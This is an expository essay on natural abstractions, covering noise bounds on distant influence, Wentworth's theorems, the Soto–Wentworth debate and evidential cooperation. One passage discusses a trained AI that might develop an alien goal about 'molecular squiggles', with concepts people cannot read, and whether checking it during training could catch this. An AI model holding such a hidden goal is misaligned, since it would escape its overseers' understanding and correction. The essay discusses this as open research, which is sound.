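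So one needs to measure how much difference a detail makes. The total variation distance between two probability distributions P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. It is also the amount of probability one would have to move from some outcomes to others to turn P into Q. Moving probability from the worst outcome to the best changes expected utility by the range of u, max u − min u, for each unit moved, and no other move changes it by more. Therefore

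|E[u(Y) | x] − E[u(Y) | x′]| ≤ (max u − min u) · TV(P[Y | x], P[Y | x′])

If pine raises the chance of shut gates from 90% to 90.01%, a citizen who values shut gates at 100 and open ones at 0 should value the pine at 0.01. That is enough to break a tie, but probably not enough to justify carrying pine up the hill.

This inequality allows much coarser summaries. Suppose any two states with the same f(X) give distributions over Y within distance δ of each other. An agent who chooses only the value of f(X), and leaves everything else about X to chance, then loses at most δ times the range of u compared with an agent who controls every detail of X.

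### Stakes against distance

In the row of people who each pass on a yes or no with a 1% chance of error, the message after n steps is "yes" with probability (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2 if it started as "yes", and (1 − 0.98ⁿ)/2 if it started as "no". The total variation distance is the difference between these probabilities, 0.98ⁿ. After 100 steps it is about 0.133, so somebody who wins £1,000 if the last person hears "yes" should pay up to £133 to make the first person say "yes" instead of "no".

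The effect on expected utility can be that large even though only 0.013 bits of the message survive, because it falls in proportion to the correlation, while information falls roughly with the square of the correlation. Measuring a faint influence in bits therefore understates its value.

Now suppose an agent cares about two distant bits. One is fragile, with a 1% chance of flipping at each step, and the other is robust because something corrects its errors. The agent puts 1,000 times more value on the fragile bit. Being able to set each bit at the start is then worth the following:

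| Steps | Value of setting the fragile bit | Value of setting the robust bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 100 | 133 | 1 |
| 200 | 18 | 1 |
| 342 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.000002 | 1 |

The two values are equal when 0.98ⁿ = 1/1,000, so n = ln 1,000 / (−ln 0.98) ≈ 342. Beyond that, an agent that has to choose will look after the robust bit, even though it cares 1,000 times more about the fragile one. If it cared a million times more, the values would be equal at 684 steps. Each doubling of the stakes adds only about 34 steps, so the stakes have to grow exponentially, by about 2% per step, to offset the distance. With a 10% chance of error at each step, 31 steps are enough to cancel a thousandfold difference in value.

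The robust bit matters to this example because an agent that cared only about the fragile bit would prefer one setting to the other at any distance. Still, at a distance of 1,000 steps, it should give up at most two billionths of its range of utility to set the bit. If it could wait until ten steps from the end, setting the bit would be worth 82% of the range.

Noise wipes out influence exponentially only if each step has at least some fixed chance of erasing every trace of what came before. For example, a 1% chance of flipping a bit has the same effect as a 2% chance of replacing it with a fresh coin toss, since half of the tosses leave the bit as it was. The factor of 0.98 is the chance that no replacement happens in a given step.

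Lengths of string behave differently, because copying errors shift them but never reset them. Suppose that two original strings differ by 1 cm, and that each copy in a chain adds a random error of about 1 cm. After 100 copies, the total variation distance between the two distributions of final lengths is 0.04, and after 10,000 it is 0.004, so a hundredfold increase in the number of copies weakens the influence only tenfold. For a quantity that drifts in this way, a thousandfold increase in the stakes can offset a millionfold increase in the number of copies. The claim that goals can offset distance only with exponentially growing stakes therefore holds for details that noise can overwrite, but not for all details.

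The bound also does not help with utility functions that have no maximum or minimum. Suppose an agent values the fragile bit 3% more at each step than at the one before. The value of controlling the bit at step n from the start is then (1.03 × 0.98)ⁿ, or about 1.009ⁿ, so the first setting of the bit matters more the further ahead the agent looks. Unbounded utility functions cause problems throughout decision theory because they make the expected value of some gambles infinite or undefined, and some theorists reject them for that reason.

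Slower growth in the stakes doesn't have this effect. The volume of space that a signal can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so stakes proportional to that volume would give the fragile bit a value of n³ × 0.98ⁿ, which rises until about step 148 and then falls towards zero.

### Details that work only in combination

The examples so far involve one or two bits, but a goal may depend on how a great many details fit together. *Noisy environment regulate utility maximizers*, a 2022 post from a project that Wentworth supervised, deals with such goals by writing each bit as +1 or −1. Any utility function of many bits is then a sum of terms, each consisting of a coefficient and the product of some set of bits. If noise replaces each bit with a fresh coin toss with probability ε, the expected value of a term with k bits shrinks by a factor of

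(1 − ε)ᵏ

A fresh toss is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so replacing even one toss makes the product average to zero.

If each bit has a 1% chance of flipping at each step, then ε = 0.02. The product of 342 bits depends on whether the number of −1s is odd or even. A goal about that product loses 99.9% of its force in one step, while a goal about a single bit takes 342 steps to lose as much.

Goals about majorities are much more resistant to noise. Suppose an agent sets 1,001 bits to "yes", and each passes independently through 100 steps with a 1% chance of flipping at each step. Any particular bit has only a 57% chance of arriving as "yes", but the chance that most of them do is about 99.999%. Wentworth compares an agent with a distant goal to a phased array, in which many small antennas send out waves timed to add up to one beam that travels a long way. Such an agent has good reason to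 write the same thing in a thousand places, but little reason to arrange a thousand bits in an intricate pattern.

The formula assumes that noise affects each bit independently. If noise instead flipped bits in pairs, the product of all the bits would stay the same, so an intricate pattern could survive such noise.

### One sender and many receivers

This argument assumes that a small f(X) exists. The Telephone theorem doesn't show that one does, because it concerns what can be learned about X from distant things, not which features of X affect them. Leon Lang pointed this out in a comment on *The Telephone Theorem*, writing that the theorem varies the "sender" of information but never the "receiver", the thing one wants to predict.

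The two directions can require summaries of very different sizes, as a fire alarm shows. Someone who only knows whether the alarm rang can have just two sets of beliefs about the temperature in the room. But the probability that the alarm will ring is different at each temperature, so an exact summary of the room for predicting the alarm needs a separate value for each temperature.

Lang's more serious worry is about the number of receivers. He wrote that if one wants to predict many different things far away, it is unclear whether one can discard any information about things nearby. If someone mails each page of a 300-page book to a different city, each city gets only one page, but together the cities get the whole book. Someone who cares only about what happens in Lima needs to know only the page sent there, but a summary that serves every distant goal must contain the entire text.

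The proof about expected utility holds for both of these people, but they need different small summaries, so the objection that good summaries depend on goals applies again.

The single summary that Wentworth proposed in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* doesn't solve this problem. Each page of the book exists at every stage of its journey, so its contents count as redundant across stages, and the summary again contains the whole text. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* describes a simpler case in which each variable in a system has one duplicate. Resampling one variable at a time then preserves everything, because the duplicate always restores the variable's value. Any common summary in such cases would not be small.

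*The Lightcone Theorem*, which Wentworth posted in 2023, covers many distant regions at once and holds exactly at finite distances. It uses the same resampling procedure but stops after T rounds. In each round, a variable's new value depends only on its neighbours, so the effects of a random draw spread by at most one step. No draw can therefore affect two regions that are at least 2T steps apart. Any number of regions that far from each other can have only the starting state X⁰ in common, so they are independent given X⁰.

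Wentworth wrote that a year earlier he would have expected such a result to hold only approximately. One reader objected that the theorem merely lets people throw away information that could never have been relevant. Wentworth agreed that it is fairly obvious in hindsight, but replied that he cares about the information discarded afterwards. The starting state X⁰ is as large as the system itself, and the resampling erases much of it, so he proposes keeping only the information in X⁰ that affects the probabilities of the final state.

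This is the summary f* again, with X⁰ in place of X and the entire final state in place of Y. It has the same defect, because an exact summary must keep every detail that leaves even a faint trace. Wentworth lists approximation as one of two main open problems, along with finding an efficient way to represent the summary. One approach is to break the resampling process into components that fade at different rates and keep those that last, but the standard measures of information involve logarithms, which diverge as probabilities approach zero. Total variation distance avoids this problem. But X⁰ is the starting point of a mathematical procedure and needn't be an earlier state of the world, so a bound on its influence would not by itself determine what an agent can achieve by changing X.

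### Observing and intervening

Suppose the keeper on the coast always rings a bell when he lights the beacon. A villager who listens for the bell can predict whether the town will shut its gates just as well as someone who inspects the fire. Whether the bell is ringing therefore screens off everything else about the beacon from the gates. But ringing the bell without lighting the fire would not make the town shut its gates.

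P[Y | X] is the probability of Y when X is observed in a certain state. Someone choosing the state of X needs P[Y | do(X)], which is causal inference notation for the probability of Y when X is set from outside. The proof about expected utility works equally well with do(X) in place of X, but its first premise then has to be that two states with the same f(X) have the same effect on Y when an agent brings them about.

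The observational and interventional claims agree if nothing outside X influences both X and Y, and if every combination of details in X sometimes occurs. The bell violates the second condition, because in ordinary life it never rings without a fire. If it occasionally did, observers would see the gates stay open, and the bell would no longer screen off the fire.

A tree's DNA violates the first condition. It helps predict the DNA of distant trees of the same species, because they share ancestors, but editing it doesn't change those trees. The typical sequence might therefore be a natural abstraction for someone who wants to learn about forests elsewhere, but useless for controlling them. Wentworth's claim that agents with different distant goals will compete to control f(X) requires the interventional version.

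An agent's other knowledge can also make apparently useless details valuable. In a one-time pad, a cipher that no one can break without the key, the sender combines each digit of a message with a random digit of the key. The key by itself contains no information about the message, so a summary that discards the key satisfies the screening-off condition. But to someone who has intercepted the encrypted message, each digit of the key reveals a digit of the original. The condition must therefore hold given everything else the agent knows or could find out, which is much more demanding.

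### Rewriting distant goals as near ones

Dynamic programming is a method of planning that works backwards from final outcomes to present choices. It can turn a utility function u over some distant Y into an equivalent one over the agent's present actions A:

u′(a) = E[u(Y) | do(A = a)]

An agent that maximises u′ makes the same choices as one that maximises u, even though u′ concerns only what the agent is doing now. If every distant goal is also a goal about things nearby, the distinction between distant and nearby goals may seem meaningless.

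Wentworth raised this worry when Adam Shimi suggested to him that optimisation of distant things might be important. His later answer was that every distant goal can be rewritten as an equivalent near one, but not every near goal can be rewritten as a distant one. Goals about present actions exclude almost nothing, since one could describe even a rock as "wanting" to do whatever it does. Wentworth acknowledged that he had not yet shown that optimisation at a distance excludes anything either.

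Suppose the beacon has 1,000 possible detailed states. A goal about the beacon can assign each state a different value, which takes 1,000 numbers. If the gates respond only to whether the beacon is lit, a goal about the gates gives every lit state one value and every unlit state another. Most goals about the beacon therefore correspond to no goal about the gates.

If faint traces of the fragile bit remain, though, a goal about its present value can also be rewritten as a distant goal. An agent that puts a value of 1 on the bit being "yes" now makes the same choices about it as an agent that puts a value of 1/0.98ⁿ on its being "yes" n steps later. The required value is 1,000 after 342 steps and about 600 million after 1,000 steps. Because a distant goal with enormous stakes can lead to the same choices as a goal about a fragile detail nearby, Wentworth's answer requires a limit on the stakes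 as well as the distance.

Wentworth also proved a limit on how precisely agents can steer distant things, whatever their utility functions. He measures steering in bits of optimisation. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box, and someone tilts and shakes the box so that the marble ends up in one of the four slots on the lower side. This halves the number of possible slots twice, so it counts as two bits. More generally, the number of bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D of the actual probabilities from the reference probabilities, where the reference probabilities describe what would happen without the agent's steering.

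The proof considers two successive layers, Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁, between the agent and its target. The divergence for both layers together equals D(Mₙ), because the step from one layer to the next works in the same way with or without steering and so adds nothing. It also equals D(Mₙ₊₁) plus a remainder that can't be negative. Therefore

D(Mₙ₊₁) ≤ D(Mₙ)

and the number of bits of optimisation can't grow with distance. Setting the noisy bit to "yes", when it would otherwise be a fair coin toss, takes one bit of optimisation, of which 0.013 bits are left after 100 steps. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this into a limit on expected utility. The agent can gain at most about 0.067 of its range of utility compared with leaving the bit to chance, and its actual gain is at most 0.066.

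Choosing the reference probabilities is less straightforward. One reader imagined a video-game player who controls 10,000 on–off inputs per second for an hour, and calculated that the player can guarantee an event only if its probability was already at least 2⁻³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Wentworth said that this was the right intuition. Another reader pointed out that the calculation assumes the inputs would otherwise be random, whereas a game that nobody is playing receives no button presses. Compared with that reference, pressing a single button counts as infinitely many bits, so the theorem sets no limit.

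## Goals about fine detail in distant places

The proof about expected utility allows any distant outcome Y, from whether a town shuts its gates to the exact position of one molecule next week. A goal about a single molecule looks like a counterexample to the reply, because pressure and temperature don't describe individual molecules.

### One molecule in a box of gas

Martín Soto, a researcher interested in how concepts depend on the observer, raised this case with Wentworth in 2024. He suggested that people find the concept of pressure useful because they are large-scale patterns themselves and so care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared where one particular molecule was would have no use for it.

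Wentworth answered that pressure, volume and temperature would still be the right summary for that person. Suppose they want to predict the molecule's position from data on the same gas at an earlier time. If the two times are not too close together, the pressure, volume and temperature contain almost all the information in the earlier data about the later state of the gas. The molecule's position is part of that state, so the same is true of the information about its position.

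In symbols, let Y be the complete later state and Yᵢ the position of one molecule. If f(X) screens off X from Y, then

P[Yᵢ | X] = Σ P[Y | X] = Σ P[Y | f(X)] = P[Yᵢ | f(X)]

where the sums run over everything in Y except Yᵢ. A summary that is sufficient for the whole gas is therefore sufficient for each molecule in it.

Someone who knows a gas's volume, pressure and temperature may still know very little about where one molecule is. In a one-litre box, the molecule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in any particular cubic centimetre, and in a ten-litre box the chance is 1 in 10,000. Knowing the volume therefore helps a bit, but the pressure and temperature then add nothing. Wentworth also mentioned a person who cares only about the tenth binary digit of the molecule's position. In a box one metre long, this digit depends on whether the molecule is in an odd or an even slice, each about a millimetre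 thick. The person can't do better than a 50% guess, so the right summary for them is empty and they need no abstractions.

Soto disagreed. The possible detailed states of the gas can be grouped by pressure or by the molecule's position, and the two groupings are independent, like top and bottom versus rim and middle in the pixel game. Knowing the pressure therefore doesn't help locate the molecule. He concluded that pressure is a good summary for some questions and not for others.

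These claims are compatible. A summary can contain everything that X reveals about Y even if X reveals nothing.

Wentworth replied that an agent can't freely choose which sorting of states to track. Its observations determine which states it can tell apart, and it can then only choose which of those distinctions to ignore. Real observations have limited precision, and because of chaos, predicting the molecule's position much later any better than pressure, volume and temperature allow would take extremely precise data about the earlier state.

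A rough calculation shows what "much later" means here. Suppose the box contains one carbon dioxide molecule among nitrogen molecules, so that it is clear which molecule the goal is about. It collides several billion times a second, and each collision magnifies errors at least a hundredfold. Someone who knew every molecule's position to within a billionth of a molecule's width could predict its exact path for only about five collisions, which take less than a billionth of a second. Its rough location stays predictable for much longer, because it drifts slowly among the other molecules. If the air in a box 10 cm across is still, the correlation between the side where the molecule starts and the side where it ends up falls by nearly two-thirds every minute or so. After ten minutes it is below 0.0001.

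Soto then restated the position in terms he could accept. An observer's senses limit the distinctions it can draw, and it can choose only which of these to drop to save computation. Pressure, volume and temperature are a natural summary for people because they keep nearly all the usable information in the distinctions human senses can draw. An observer with different senses would start from different distinctions and might end up with a different summary. The summary may also depend on the goal if it is defined by reference to a single target. Somebody who wants to track a detail that their senses can't reveal has no way to do so. Wentworth agreed with all of this.

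So Soto conceded that wanting to track the molecule doesn't make it possible, and Wentworth conceded that natural summaries depend on the observer's senses.

### Observers who draw different distinctions

Some philosophers of physics hold a view like Soto's. In *How macrostates come about?*, Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó describe a system's large-scale states as groups of its detailed states, and say that the interaction between system and observer imposes this grouping. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives a simpler example of two systems that explore the same world and are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first will form a concept of blue.

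Wentworth's concession matters less for the gas than one might expect, because each hundredfold improvement in precision lets an observer follow the molecule through only one more collision. Two observers whose instruments differ in precision by a factor of a billion will therefore have the same summary for predicting the gas ten minutes later. The cameras also illustrate two separate limits, one on what a system can learn about a detail and one on what that detail can affect. A system without colour vision can't learn the colour of a berry, but the colour can still affect which birds eat it and where its seeds end up. The reply to the goal-relativity objection mainly concerns the second limit.

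Soto extended this argument in a follow-up essay, *Why does generalization work*. He argued that calling pressure a natural variable is circular. Pressure is easy to derive from temperature and helps predict whether a person can survive in a room, but that makes it a natural choice only for someone who already tracks temperature and cares about survival. According to Soto, people can easily measure pressure for the same reason that it can easily kill them, which is that human bodies and pressure are patterns of the same sort. An electron's exact position is hard for people to track and for that reason rarely matters to them. He wondered whether a universe that looks random to us could be full of complex patterns, even observers, that we cannot recognise.

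One reader of the original exchange suggested that natural concepts pick out the parts of the world that can affect a surprising amount. Soto answered that every way of sorting states has equally many other sortings that depend on it. For example, a system with four states can be divided into two pairs in three ways, each independent of the other two. If every question about the system counts equally, none of the three is more useful than the others.

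Distance breaks this symmetry. Suppose that noise preserves only whether the system started in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}. Knowing which of those two sets it started in then helps predict its later state, but knowing whether it started in {1, 3} or {2, 4} doesn't help predict any feature of that state.

But Soto could object that what counts as noise also depends on the observer. Chaos by itself destroys no information, so whether the molecule is on the left today still corresponds to a definite property of the positions and velocities of all the molecules in next year's gas. For an agent that could measure and control such properties, the gas would preserve all the information. So the reply relies on limits to measurement and control that all agents share, as well as on the physics of the gas.

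A commenter on Soto's essay gave one reason to think such limits exist. Human concepts of colour cover continuous ranges of wavelength, so a rough measurement is enough to apply them. If "red" covered 402, 505 and 780 nanometres but not the wavelengths in between, averages would be useless, and every observer would have to measure more precisely. Greater precision requires more bits, and handling bits takes a minimum amount of physical resources. Another reader asked for a mathematical model of a universe in which two independent sets of patterns, each including agents, share the same low-level states without occupying separate halves of them. Soto agreed that this was the right next question but didn't offer a model. He regards how much observers converge as an open quantitative question.

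### What a goal is about and what serves it

Suppose someone's utility is 1 if the carbon dioxide molecule is in a particular cubic centimetre of the box at noon tomorrow, and 0 otherwise. Let V be the volume of the box in cubic centimetres. The expected utility of any state of the gas today is then

E[u(Y) | X] = E[u(Y) | f(X)] = 1/V

This person should move the gas to a smaller box that still contains the chosen spot. Shrinking the box from a litre to a tenth of a litre raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. Volume is the only thing about the gas today that gives them a reason to prefer one state to another, but they still want one molecule to be in one place.

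The reply therefore restricts the means of pursuing a distant goal, but the goal's object can be as fine-grained as anyone likes. Wentworth's claim in the discussion of *Abstractions are not Natural* is also about means. He said that even for an agent with such a goal, using natural abstractions takes less computation than simulating the world at the level of quantum physics, possibly exponentially less.

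The person with the molecule could also wait until just before noon, then find the molecule and move it. Or they could cool the gas below about −210 °C, where nitrogen freezes and the molecules mostly stay in place. A molecule's position in a cold solid can last for years, so fine-grained details aren't always fragile, and agents can sometimes make fragile details durable.

### A probe with stored instructions

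Someone can also achieve a goal about individual atoms near another star. Suppose they want 1,000 sites on the surface of a cold crystal there to be filled or empty in a pattern chosen by tossing a coin for each site. Physicists at IBM did something similar on Earth in 1989, when they arranged 35 xenon atoms on a metal surface to spell the company's initials.

If each site is equally likely to be filled or empty, the pattern has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of arising by itself, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. But the person can launch a probe that carries the pattern in its memory and a machine for moving atoms. Suppose the journey takes 10,000 years, and each stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping every century. The probe carries several copies of every bit, and once a century it resets all the copies to whatever the majority of them say. If errors are independent and the resetting always works, the chances are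 as follows:

| Copies of each bit | Chance that the whole pattern arrives intact |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻²⁴⁷ |
| 3 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 5 | 37% |
| 7 | 97% |
| 9 | 99.9% |

This is consistent with the reply, because the sender cares about the 1,000 stored bits, which the copies protect, but not about the exact voltage in each memory cell. Someone who wanted a different pattern on the crystal would want the same bits to have different values. Nobody at home has to predict where the distant atoms will be, because the probe finds and moves them after it arrives.

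The sender does need a concept of this particular pattern, though, and that concept is useless to nearly everyone else. How much information the probe must carry also depends on the goal. A checkerboard would require only a short rule, but a probe that can carry out any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible orders needs 1,000 bits. An arbitrary pattern over 6 × 10²³ sites, about the number of atoms in 12 grams of carbon, would require 6 × 10²³ bits. The summary f(X) would still screen off the rest of the probe from the crystal, but it would no longer be small.

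### Molecular squiggles

Soto had a practical worry about Wentworth's hope that researchers will learn to find natural abstractions inside a trained AI system and use them to redirect its planning towards something people want. He asked what would happen if the system had already developed a goal about "molecular squiggles", tiny molecular shapes of no interest to people. Some of its concepts might have changed to track such shapes, and people might not understand those concepts. He thought researchers could perhaps notice this by checking the system throughout training, unless concepts depended on goals so strongly that this would take a trillion checks, which seemed unlikely to him.

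Wentworth expects that capable systems can learn almost any natural abstraction when they need it, and he thought he could probably understand the squiggles once he paid attention to them.

A squiggle is a much easier target than the position of a gas molecule. The bonds between carbon atoms are more than 100 times stronger than the typical thermal energy at room temperature, so a molecule can keep its shape for a very long time. A system with the goal of filling a galaxy with squiggles would need energy, factories and a well-protected record of the shape. A system with the goal of filling it with something else would need much the same things, except for the content of the record.

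If it succeeded, the shape would become redundant information in the usual sense, because anyone could learn it from any squiggle. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* made the related point that if systems A and B played the pixel game on the same board, A would have to learn about the rim and the middle to predict what B would do. Strange goals can therefore create natural abstractions for other agents, if whoever has those goals is powerful enough to affect what the others see.

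### Wanting what one will never hear about

The reply concerns the effects of X on Y and doesn't require any news to travel back from Y, so it doesn't need the claim that agents can only care about things that reach them. If that claim were true, the goal of the person who launched the probe would be impossible, because they will have been dead for thousands of years when it arrives. The problem of fine-grained distant goals would also largely disappear.

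The claim also seems false of people. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger on a train who describes her ambitions and her chances of success. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows they will never meet again and that his desire won't last. In another example, he meets a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and he strongly wants the stranger to be cured. The cure comes much later, when he has forgotten the meeting. He also wants Venice never to be destroyed, even after his death.

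Parfit uses the case of the disease to test the theory of well-being that fulfilling any of a person's desires makes their life go better. He rejects the theory because he finds it implausible that the stranger's cure would be good for him. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, defends the theory and accepts that the cure would be good for Parfit. Both take for granted that people can have desires like the one for the stranger's cure. On Lukas's account, a desire is satisfied if what the person wants is the case, whether or not they ever find out.

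Lukas's other examples include wanting people in the 29th century to flourish and wanting the total number of atoms in the universe to be prime. The goal about atoms is about as fine-grained as a goal can be, because adding or removing one atom can change whether the total is prime. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and about one number in 184 of that size is prime. Without an exact count, nobody could improve the odds by creating or destroying atoms. People can want the number to be prime, but the best summary of any nearby system for this purpose contains no information. By contrast, someone who wants the sick stranger to recover can give money to the hospital.

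A commenter on the Soto–Wentworth exchange raised a more general objection based on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Agents with different final goals may all need the same natural abstractions as means. But an agent with an unnatural final goal will need extra concepts to describe that goal, and the argument about means doesn't rule this out. As a possible human example, the commenter asked whether anyone except a religious Jew would develop the concept of a kosher animal.

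This objection seems correct, though the extra concepts needn't be very alien. Under the basic rule, kosher land animals must have split hooves and chew the cud, so one can define the category by combining a few ordinary concepts. The coin-toss pattern is harder to define, because one can describe it only by listing all 1,000 sites.

The commenter also doubted that people could easily learn an AI system's final concepts. Forming a concept from regularities in one's own observations is different from understanding someone else's concept, which may depend on many layers of other concepts. The commenter thought the gas was a misleading example because it has one obvious summary and no useful levels between that summary and the individual molecules. Most situations have many possible summaries at many levels, and an agent with limited resources learns only a few of them.

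### Selection and the content of goals

Soto expected evolved goals to concern things that agents can observe, because mechanisms for pursuing a goal would serve no purpose if the agent couldn't track what the goal was about. For example, suppose a mutation made an animal want a distant star to contain more iron. Natural selection wouldn't favour this desire if it never affected the animal's behaviour, and would work against it if the animal wasted food or time on it. Soto suggested that, similarly, training might start to produce an alien goal in an AI system, but the system would perform badly because it lacked the concepts needed to pursue that goal, and further training would then remove it.

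The argument is plausible but limited. Selection acts on behaviour in the environment where it takes place, but a goal that improves behaviour there may also apply to things far beyond it. Sympathy for a sick neighbour can be useful to someone who will need help later, and the same feeling extends to a stranger on a train. Parfit wants somebody he will never see again to recover, and this desire uses concepts he needs every day. So selection gives some reason to expect goals to be in terms of natural concepts, but not to expect them to be only about things the agent can observe or affect.

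*Abstractions are not Natural* proposes a theorem that would support a stronger conclusion. The theorem would show that no strategy can maximise a utility function better than a random one unless the function is in terms of natural abstractions. It might then follow that any agent that achieves its goals must use those abstractions, and that observers must be able to state its goals in terms of them. The post asks whether anybody has done such work, but nobody in the discussion pointed to a proof.

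The strong version seems false in the case of the probe. The probe's owner wants an arbitrary arrangement of atoms and has a 99.9% chance of getting it, compared with 10⁻³⁰¹ for a random strategy. One could avoid this conclusion by counting every pattern that a memory can store as a natural abstraction, but the theorem would then exclude very little.

A weaker result follows easily from the proof about expected utility. Any goal about Y splits into two parts:

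u(Y) = E[u(Y) | f(X)] + remainder

If f(X) also screens off X from Y under interventions, the remainder averages to zero whatever state of X the agent brings about. The agent can therefore affect its expected utility only through E[u(Y) | f(X)], which is a function of the transmitted summary. For the person with the molecule, this part of the goal is 1/V. If this part is the same for every value of f(X), nothing the agent does to X is better than acting at random. This result is close to the proposed theorem, but it describes only the part of a goal that an agent can pursue through X and doesn't require the whole goal to be in natural terms.

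### Regions that no signal can reach

Some places are too far away for any probe. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16 billion light years away. For any Y in such a region and any nearby X,

P[Y | do(X)] = P[Y]

Changing X has no effect on Y, so the transmitted summary is empty. People can still care about what happens in X. For example, a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible in the universe has no obvious reason to exclude places that light can't reach.

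Nearby things can be informative about distant regions if the same laws hold in both. Measuring the spectrum of hydrogen in a laboratory also tells us what hydrogen is like in those regions. Studying evolution on Earth may provide some hints about living things elsewhere, including what they value. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that people can obtain at least weak evidence about the goals of distant agents. All of this information is very general. The position of a molecule in a box on Earth, or the DNA of a single tree, would add hardly anything to it.

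Decisions can be informative too. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past* describes a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of it, move the copy far away, and give both systems the same inputs. Each can either send a million dollars to the other or keep a thousand for itself. Since they are identical, both will make the same choice. Each ends up with a million if they send the money and a thousand if they don't.

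Causal decision theory advises each system to keep the thousand dollars, because its choice can't affect what the other one does. Evidential decision theory advises it to send the million, because sending is excellent evidence that the other system will send a million too. The copies don't even have to be perfect. If the two choices match with probability q, evidential decision theory recommends sending the money when

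q × 1,000,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

which is true for any q above 50.05%. For the beacon, the distinction between observing X and setting X mattered because of special cases like the bell. Here it determines whether a nearby decision can serve a distant goal at all.

Oesterheld applies this reasoning to civilisations that can never interact. If people take the values of similar agents elsewhere into account, that is evidence that those agents do the same for them. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) notes that agents who use causal decision theory won't cooperate in such cases, and that it would be foolish to cooperate with them. Two evidential agents could cooperate if each believed that they would probably reach the same decision.

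Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, turns the idea into a bargaining problem. Each agent has a type, which consists of its values and its circumstances, and p(t′ | t) is the probability that an agent of type t gives to any other agent's being of type t′. He assumes that utilities add up across regions. This suits someone who cares about total happiness, but not someone who cares about average happiness. When there are very many agents, a compromise benefits type t if

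Σ p(t′ | t) × (gain from each agent of type t′) > p(t | t) × (loss from each agent of type t)

where the sum covers all the other types. Suppose there are two types, and each agent that compromises costs its own type 10 units of value but gives the other type 30. If an agent thinks that half of the others are of the other type, it expects a gain of 15 for a loss of 5. At a quarter, gain and loss are both 7.5, and below that the compromise isn't worth it. Treutlein also includes doubts about whether the others are similar enough, or use the right decision theory, in these probabilities.

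Without signals, the agents can't negotiate, so each has to work out the same compromise alone. Treutlein suggests that they might all settle on the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the gains from cooperation, because it follows from plausible axioms that anyone could discover. He shows that a subgroup can sometimes do better by making its own deal. He leaves open what the agents should assume would happen without cooperation. Nobody can test any of this by observing the distant regions. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute that did some of the early work, lists papers up to 2025 in its *Overview* but says the topic isn't currently a priority.

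Even if this kind of cooperation works, it can do very little for arbitrary fine-grained goals. Someone who wants the coin-toss pattern on a crystal in an unreachable galaxy can't send the 1,000 bits, and willing agents there would have about a 10⁻³⁰¹ chance of guessing them. In a large enough universe, some agents elsewhere might want the same pattern, but they would have reason to make it anyway. They would also be so rare that other agents would have almost nothing to gain from including them in a compromise. Oesterheld's practical recommendations are much more general. He wants people to promote ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and to make sure that their descendants, who should be better at working out what distant agents want, cooperate with those agents too.

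## Goals about nearby things and the agent's own states

Wentworth's reply covers only goals that do not explicitly involve things close to X, but people have many goals that do. Someone with a headache wants it to stop, and someone who has lost a wedding ring usually wants that ring back, even if a jeweller could make an identical one.

Whether a goal is close depends on which system one is summarising. A headache is close to the nerves in the sufferer's head but far from the factory that makes the aspirin. If X is the factory and Y is the headache, many noisy steps separate them, so the proof about expected utility applies and the sufferer has no reason to care about exact voltages in the factory's computers. The proof does not apply if X is the sufferer's own head, because too few noisy steps separate it from the headache. The reply therefore applies to a local goal for every system the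 agent has to deal with except the few near the goal's object.

### The pixel game

In the pixel game from *Abstractions are not Natural*, the whole world is a board of 36 pixels. A player gets its score after a million time steps. System A wants the top half black and the bottom half white, while system B wants the outer rim white and the middle square black.

With unlimited memory, either system could use a table that lists what to do at each square. The pressure to keep programs short makes them group squares instead, and neither could make good use of the other's groups. If A could only tell the rim from the middle, it could expect no more than 18 points out of 36, the average for a random board. With A's groups, B could get at most 20 points, by turning every square white.

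A pixel keeps its colour until a player flips it, so no information is lost even over a million time steps. The transmitted summary f(X) contains the colours of all 36 pixels. The proof about expected utility still holds, but it gives neither player a reason to ignore anything.

Adding noise doesn't necessarily make the players agree. Suppose that once they stop, each pixel has a 1% chance of flipping at every step, independently of the others. The expected score of a perfect board after n steps is then

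18 + 18 × 0.98ⁿ

for both A and B. After 100 steps it is about 20.4. Both players have less and less at stake, but as long as they care at all, A still needs the halves and B still needs the rim.

A blur has a different effect. Suppose the board is a sign on a hillside, and both players' goals concern someone in the valley who sees it only as a grey patch. There are 2³⁶ possible boards, or about 69 billion, but that person can tell only how many pixels are black, which has 37 possible values. One player might want the patch darker and the other lighter, but both would need to keep count of the black pixels, and neither would need to track halves or rims. A's favourite board has 18 black pixels and B's has 16, so the two boards would look nearly the same from the valley. The reply therefore works only if the noise between X and Y preserves some features of X much better than others.

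Even in the original game, the two systems have a lot in common. Because the cursor moves one square at a time, both have to keep track of rows and columns. "Top half" means rows 1 to 3, and "middle square" means rows and columns 2 to 5, so each system could define the other's groups in one line. A commenter on the post similarly considered distance a natural abstraction but not the metre, since other cultures have measured in yards or cubits.

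### Two players on one board

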